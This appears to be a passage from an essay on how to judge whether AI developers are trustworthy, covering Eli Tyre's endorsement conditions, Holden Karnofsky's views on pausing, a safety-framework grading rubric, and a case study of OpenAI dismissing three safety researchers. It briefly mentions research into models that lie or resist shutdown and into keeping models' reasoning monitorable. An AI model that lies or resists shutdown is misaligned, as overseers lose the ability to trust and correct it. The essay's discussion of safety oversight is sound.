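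People may also take a good audit to mean more than it does. Accountants call this the expectations gap. Much of the public, for example, believes an audit guarantees there is no fraud. Similarly, an AI developer could follow its framework perfectly because the framework demands little. If auditors had examined Anthropic the month after it dropped its promise to pause, they might have found that it was fully following its new policy, which would not have helped anyone who had relied on the old promise.

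Avin and colleagues left most questions about motives out of their proposals, and auditors can reasonably do the same. People deciding whether to buy a company's product or regulate its tests often need to know only whether particular statements are true. Someone deciding whether to work there also has to guess what its leaders would do in situations the framework doesn't cover.

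## What a shared framework would have to contain

A few people have written down in advance what an AI developer would have to do to earn their support. Their lists, and the omissions in each, show much of what a shared framework would need.

### Tyre's conditions

Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk on LessWrong, published his conditions in *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that could do most of what humans can do. Tyre largely accepts the arguments that very powerful AI could be catastrophically misaligned, but he doubts they are strong enough to get the world to agree to an unprecedented global halt. He wants better evidence about how training shapes a model's behaviour.

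That evidence may be expensive. Most chatbots nearly always answer "octopus" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word. To find out why, researchers would have to locate the stage of training where the habit appears, then rerun training from that point with small changes. Tyre would like to do the same for more serious behaviour, such as lying or resisting shutdown. Only an organisation that can train models could do this, so he sees the appeal of a company that sells AI products and spends much of the proceeds on studying its models. He stresses that he is not endorsing Anthropic as it exists.

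To win his endorsement, a developer would have to meet these conditions:

- It seriously prepares to pause. Its executives say in most interviews that all companies must stop frontier development if nobody can reliably shape the motives of a superintelligence by the time one is near. Each new employee hears that the company expects to pause one day and that their shares might then collapse in value.
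- The people who decide when to pause have no financial stake in the answer. They could be a board whose members own no shares, understand the risks and can evaluate the technology.
- It repeatedly publishes its leaders' current thinking on how to recognise dangerous abilities, in statements that are explicitly non-binding.
- It has a reputation for honesty and for keeping commitments, although it may keep trade secrets.
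- It has a good record of releasing its current models safely, and it admits and corrects mistakes.
- Its security is good enough to stop other companies and countries from stealing its research or its models' weights.
- It has consistently shown good judgement, though not necessarily perfect judgement.

Tyre added the last two conditions after publishing the list. He left out a promise to stop immediately if every other leading developer agreed to stop, because he thinks that the right time to stop is a matter of judgement and that further research has scientific value.

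One reader asked him to score five companies against the list. Another guessed that all of them would "cleanly fail in every category", though Anthropic could argue for partial credit in a few. Nobody in the discussion checked this item by item. Some items would be easy to check. For example, anyone can count how often a chief executive tells interviewers that all companies may have to pause. Other items, such as a reputation for honesty, were already in dispute. A list that every company fails can still help someone decide whether to endorse any developer, but it won't help an applicant choose between two job offers.

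Some of Tyre's readers wanted the company to move more than half its computing power and capabilities researchers to safety work during a pause. A different critic thought this was asking too much of one organisation. The critic argued that a company that had just paused would be poorly suited to such work, because it would have a culture of building ever larger models, and its deals would make it rich and powerful if it resumed. In the critic's view, people's past incentives partly determine whether they are fit for a job.

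Someone pointed out that Tyre's hypothetical company had improved its decision-makers' incentives, but that is only a partial answer. His condition removes the board's financial stake, but the staff would still own shares, and a director without shares could still be attached to the project. A company could meet most of Tyre's conditions for years and still, when it mattered, be under strong pressure to fail the one about pausing.

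### Judging decisions and judging documents

Holden Karnofsky advises people to judge AI companies on their whole record or trust none of them, but he gives little guidance on what to look for in the record. He was more specific before he joined Anthropic, in his blog post *What AI companies can do today to help*. He wanted companies to work out in advance when they would stop training more powerful models, whom they would notify about a dangerous one, and who would lead such decisions. Like Tyre, he wanted them to warn employees about choices that could cost the company money. He also suggested screening staff and investors for people likely to accept those choices.

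Karnofsky thought a company's commitments about such situations should generally be non-binding, since nobody can predict the future in enough detail to write binding ones. He still expected that having made a commitment could make a company more likely to do the right thing. But non-binding commitments make the company harder to judge, because it can't break them. At most, a critic could fault the company for not explaining why its thinking had changed.

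Karnofsky and Tyre differ more over the decision to stop. Speaking for himself rather than Anthropic, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he would not tie a pause to a particular level of ability. If he had a strong case that a model was not trying to take over the world, he would see no good reason to pause, however capable it was. If the model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop. Between those cases, his decision would depend on what a pause could accomplish, such as persuading governments to regulate or rivals to stop. He called this an inherently difficult political judgement.

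Most real cases would probably fall in between, and an outsider could hardly ever show that a company had judged one of them wrongly. Who makes a judgement matters more when nobody can check it, so Tyre's demand for decision-makers without shares makes most sense in these cases.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) is much narrower. It proposes grading a company's safety framework from A to F on seven criteria, divided into 21 indicators. Two criteria concern whether the framework would work if the company followed it: credibility (whether there is good reason to expect it to keep risks acceptable) and robustness (whether it would still do so as circumstances change). Three concern whether the company is likely to follow it: feasibility, compliance, and empowerment (whether the responsible staff have enough resources and authority). The last two,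 transparency and external scrutiny, concern whether outsiders could tell if the framework would work and if the company is likely to follow it.

This separation is useful because a framework can be excellent on paper but impossible to follow, and a useless one can be easy to follow. The rubric has no criterion for whether a company's leaders are honest, although dishonest leaders could make a framework ineffective even if it scored highly on all seven criteria. Tyre asks about honesty directly, but he doesn't say how much dishonesty would make him withdraw his endorsement of a company.

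### The parts of a framework

None of these lists would have settled the disputes described in earlier sections, because the people involved often disagreed about things the lists take for granted. The table sets out ten things that anyone judging a developer would need to state. Parts marked "Synthesis" are not found in any single source and are inferred here from those disputes.

| Part | What to state | Where it comes from |
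|---|---|---|
| Who is judged | The company, named leaders, or a written policy | Synthesis, from the argument over whether one can trust a company at all |
| The task | What people trust them to do | Baier; Mayer and colleagues |
| The standard | The rule, and whether the company, a law or a critic wrote it | Ngo asked for a standard; recording its author is synthesis |
| Threshold and comparison class | How good is good enough, and compared with whom | Ngo; Karnofsky, who compares a company with rivals trying to succeed |
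| Grades of evidence | How far other people can check each fact | Synthesis, adapted from the assurance levels for audits |
| Changed commitments | When a change counts against the company | Synthesis, from the disputes over broken and rewritten promises |
| Motive | What the conduct shows about anyone's reasons | Synthesis, using a test of Karnofsky's |
| Combination | Whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another | Berg and colleagues on scope and weight; Tyre on minimum conditions |
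| The judge's interests | What the person judging stands to gain or lose | Synthesis, from the disclosures that Ngo, Carlsmith and Karnofsky made |
| What would change the verdict | The evidence that would reverse it | Samin, who gave similar advice to Anthropic's staff |

A shared framework could sort evidence into five grades, according to how easily other people could catch an error. The best is a record anyone can check, such as a published policy. Next is a private record that a named outsider has examined, then a detailed first-hand account by a named person. A general description from one of the parties ranks fourth, and rumour ranks last. A grade does not establish whether a particular claim is true.

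When a company changes its commitments, a workable rule is to judge each act by the text in force at the time, as an ordinary outsider would have read it. Openly revising a promise is then not a breach, but quietly weakening one should count against the company even if the new text is sensible.

It is important to read a promise as outsiders would have read it, because its designers may remember it differently. Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of safety frameworks with METR, told 80,000 Hours that neither he nor METR had intended them mainly as promises to pause alone. He said METR's original materials let a company continue if its rivals were going ahead with equally capable and equally unprotected models, though the company was supposed to be open about doing so. His account is relevant to what METR proposed, but it can't settle what Anthropic promised, because Anthropic published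 its own text and readers relied on that.

Karnofsky tests the motive behind any supposedly public-spirited decision by asking, "Could this same decision be justified by just wanting to commercialize successfully?" If it could, the decision is weak evidence of benevolence. Accusations should be treated with the same caution, since an act is good evidence of a bad motive only if it would have been much less likely under an innocent one. Karnofsky also observes that if a company acts responsibly only for the publicity, enough people must care about AI risk to make the publicity worth having.

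The right way to combine the findings depends on the task. A customer comparing chatbots can reasonably let good privacy make up for slow support. Minimum conditions make more sense for judging whether a developer would stop a dangerous model, because an excellent privacy record can't make up for refusing to stop it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the attack, and Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

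After firing three AI safety researchers, OpenAI wrote that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

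The three replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in social media posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, orally but not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. Wang said she was told she had been dismissed for accessing an executive's email. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch bad behaviour. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

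Much of the public argument was about whether OpenAI could be trusted, which combines several questions. Anyone judging this would first have to decide whether to assess the company as a whole, the managers who made the decision, or the policy they said they were enforcing. The managers might have applied a vague policy in good faith, or used a sensible one as a pretext. The letter's complaint is mainly about the managers' decision and the rules, and its signatories say they are immensely proud to have worked at OpenAI.

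The two sides are also talking about different kinds of trust. OpenAI said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", meaning that it must trust employees to protect information. The researchers want employees to be able to trust OpenAI to let them raise concerns and work with outside safety groups without fear. Both could be right, because OpenAI might have had good reason to stop trusting Korbak and also have given his colleagues good reason to stop trusting OpenAI. The letter is about whether employees can trust OpenAI, so that is the question to judge here.

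OpenAI and the dismissed researchers seem to share a standard. OpenAI says the three broke clear policies and that safety concerns had nothing to do with their dismissal. Korbak and colleagues say they acted within the company's norms at the time. Both defences rest on the principle that an employer shouldn't dismiss people for raising safety concerns or for conduct its rules allowed. The researchers add that employees should get a chance to answer allegations against them, and complain that nobody had asked them about a rumour involving a board-level memo. OpenAI has not publicly accepted that additional standard, so anyone who applies it should note that it comes from the critics.

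A single dismissal for permitted conduct would breach the shared standard, but how serious the breach was would depend more on which companies OpenAI was compared with. Many ordinary companies would promptly dismiss someone they thought had mishandled secrets, and would say little about it in public. The letter rejects that comparison, arguing that OpenAI "is not a normal company" and that safety staff see risks before anyone else does. A regulator might choose a different comparison, such as how other developers treat staff who work with METR.

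The evidence about the dismissals is uneven, though nobody disputes that they happened. Wang gives a detailed account. She says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked, after she no longer needed it. She says the two inboxes appeared together, and that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's records should show whether she asked IT to remove her access and whether she reported opening the email. Korbak's account of what OpenAI told him is also first-hand, but only the people who were there can confirm it. OpenAI's allegation of a "pattern of misconduct" should get a lower grade until the company gives particulars, even though it has the records and the researchers may not. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for saying so little, so its silence is weak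 evidence that it has nothing to show.

The letter is also less specific in places than it first appears. It says Korbak "made every effort" to follow policies that OpenAI was developing in real time, but he could have done so and still have broken one. It says Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, so the dispute may be about whether he removed enough. The authors also deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article about whether OpenAI's latest models were harder to monitor, but OpenAI's public statements don't accuse them of that leak.

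The sharpest factual disagreement is over whether the rules changed. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say that conduct considered normal in September became grounds for dismissal. If the rules changed, OpenAI should judge earlier conduct by the old ones. Dated copies of the policies, and of the messages that announced them to staff, could settle much of the dispute. Dismissing METR's main technical contact doesn't break Sam Altman's separate pledge to give outside evaluators employee-level access, but it could make the pledge harder to carry out.

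The fact that two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation doesn't establish a motive. People who deal with outside investigators have more chances to breach rules about confidential information, so an honest crackdown would also affect them disproportionately. Karnofsky's question doesn't establish a motive either. A company protecting its reputation might have dismissed these researchers, but so might one that took security very seriously, which is one of Tyre's conditions. A case where OpenAI treated someone outside the safety team more leniently for similar conduct would be better evidence.

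OpenAI's denial and Korbak's account may not conflict. If OpenAI objected to how he shared information with METR, its managers could sincerely say that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety concerns, and he could just as sincerely say that the company had punished him for doing safety work. They would then be disagreeing about how freely safety staff should talk to outsiders, and a record of what he sent to METR could not resolve that.

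The three cases need separate findings. OpenAI describes them in one sentence, and the letter presents the people dismissed as one wronged group, but the facts about Wang's inbox are not evidence of what Korbak told METR. The findings shouldn't be averaged either, since two justified dismissals wouldn't excuse an unjustified one.

Nearly everyone who could judge the matter has an interest in it. OpenAI's oversight bodies are part of OpenAI. The researchers have careers and reputations to protect. METR knows what Korbak told it, but it depends on OpenAI for access and took part in the conversations. The best judge would be someone with no such interest who could read the policies, the messages and the investigation file.

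Such a judge could say in advance what evidence would support each side. A clear policy announced before the conduct, together with messages that plainly broke it, would support OpenAI, while IT records matching Wang's account would support her unless the investigation found something else. Later events can also test predictions. Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or sharply limiting auditors' access. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, so the relationship survived, but the agreement doesn't show whether auditors have less access than they would have had otherwise.

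### Whether people can agree on what trustworthiness is

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that people will never settle the proper use of some terms, such as "art", "democracy" and "social justice", however carefully they argue. These are terms of praise for concepts with several parts, and people can reasonably differ over which parts matter most. Two people who agree on every fact about a country may still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because one cares most about elections and the other about equality.

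Trustworthiness seems to fit Gallie's account of contested concepts. To call a company trustworthy is to praise it, and people give different weight to its honesty, competence and concern for others. If Gallie's account applies, no framework will produce a definition that both Anthropic's defenders and its critics accept.

A framework doesn't need an agreed definition of trustworthiness. The claim "OpenAI dismissed an employee for conduct its rules allowed" can be true or false however trustworthiness is defined. People would still disagree about which task, threshold and weights to choose, but readers could see those choices. Gallie thought people would argue better once they recognised that a rival use of a concept was a serious one.

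The objection still limits what a framework can do. Two sensible applicants may read the same ten careful findings about OpenAI and make different decisions about whether to work there.

Gallie also required rival users of a concept to acknowledge a common model, an original achievement they are all trying to continue. Without one, they might be using the same word for different things. People who judge AI developers share no such model. Some would look to auditors or aviation, and others to successful technology companies, so anyone judging a developer has good reason to name the comparison they are using.

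### Whether companies would write the criteria

Some critics think developers already have too much control over how others judge them. Developers can decide what outside evaluators may examine and then present the results in the most flattering way. A shared framework could make this worse if companies helped write it, since they would favour criteria they already met. These critics also think that safety researchers are too polite to developers, and that a friendly exchange of clarifications suits companies that are racing ahead with development.

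The history of safety frameworks gives this some support. Karnofsky helped invent them while he was married to one of Anthropic's founders. By July 2025, as he told 80,000 Hours, much of his work at Anthropic was on revising the company's framework. He has been open about these interests, and METR is independent of Anthropic. But one of the most influential standards in the industry still came partly from people close to a company it was meant to restrain.

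A framework that records who wrote each standard makes such influence visible, and critics can still bring their own standards. Writing Tyre's list required no developer's permission, and one reader guessed that every company fails it. Evaluators can also state which parts of a company they were not allowed to examine, or refuse the work if the company won't let them say so.

Critics can be precise without being lenient. They can give a company no credit for claims it won't let anyone check, and can accuse it of a serious breach in harsh language, as long as readers can tell which rule they say it broke. Requiring precision does slow critics down, because a company can answer every charge by asking for more detail. To limit this, critics should have to supply only the details their claim depends on. For example, someone who says that OpenAI gave no public particulars about the dismissals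 shouldn't have to explain its motives.

Companies would still hold most of the evidence, and the most a framework can do about that is give their unsupported statements a lower grade.

### Agreement in words only

People might also agree on every part of the framework and still disagree about whether to trust a developer, because they have different views of the danger. Suppose two people agree that a company is 90% likely to stop training if its models become dangerous. Whether each of them finds 90% good enough depends on how likely they think the models are to become dangerous.

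Let $d$ be the probability that the company's models reach a point where carrying on would cause a catastrophe, and $r$ the probability that the company would stop in time. If someone will accept a total risk of at most $t$, then

$$d(1-r) \le t, \quad\text{so}\quad r \ge 1 - \frac{t}{d}.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that both people will accept a 1% risk. If one of them puts $d$ at 50%, the company must be at least 98% likely to stop, so 90% falls well short. If the other puts $d$ at 2%, the company only has to be 50% likely to stop, so 90% is more than enough. Someone who puts $d$ at 1% or lower doesn't need the company to be reliable at all.

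With the OpenAI dismissals, two readers might likewise agree that OpenAI treated Wang unfairly but disagree about whether this was an ordinary employment grievance or the loss of what the letter calls "an essential safety mechanism".

The best reply is to require people to state their estimate of the danger alongside the threshold. Few can give an exact figure, but a rough range is often enough to show whether differing estimates explain the disagreement. If they do, people can argue about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe instead of about OpenAI's personnel decisions, which are poor evidence on that question.
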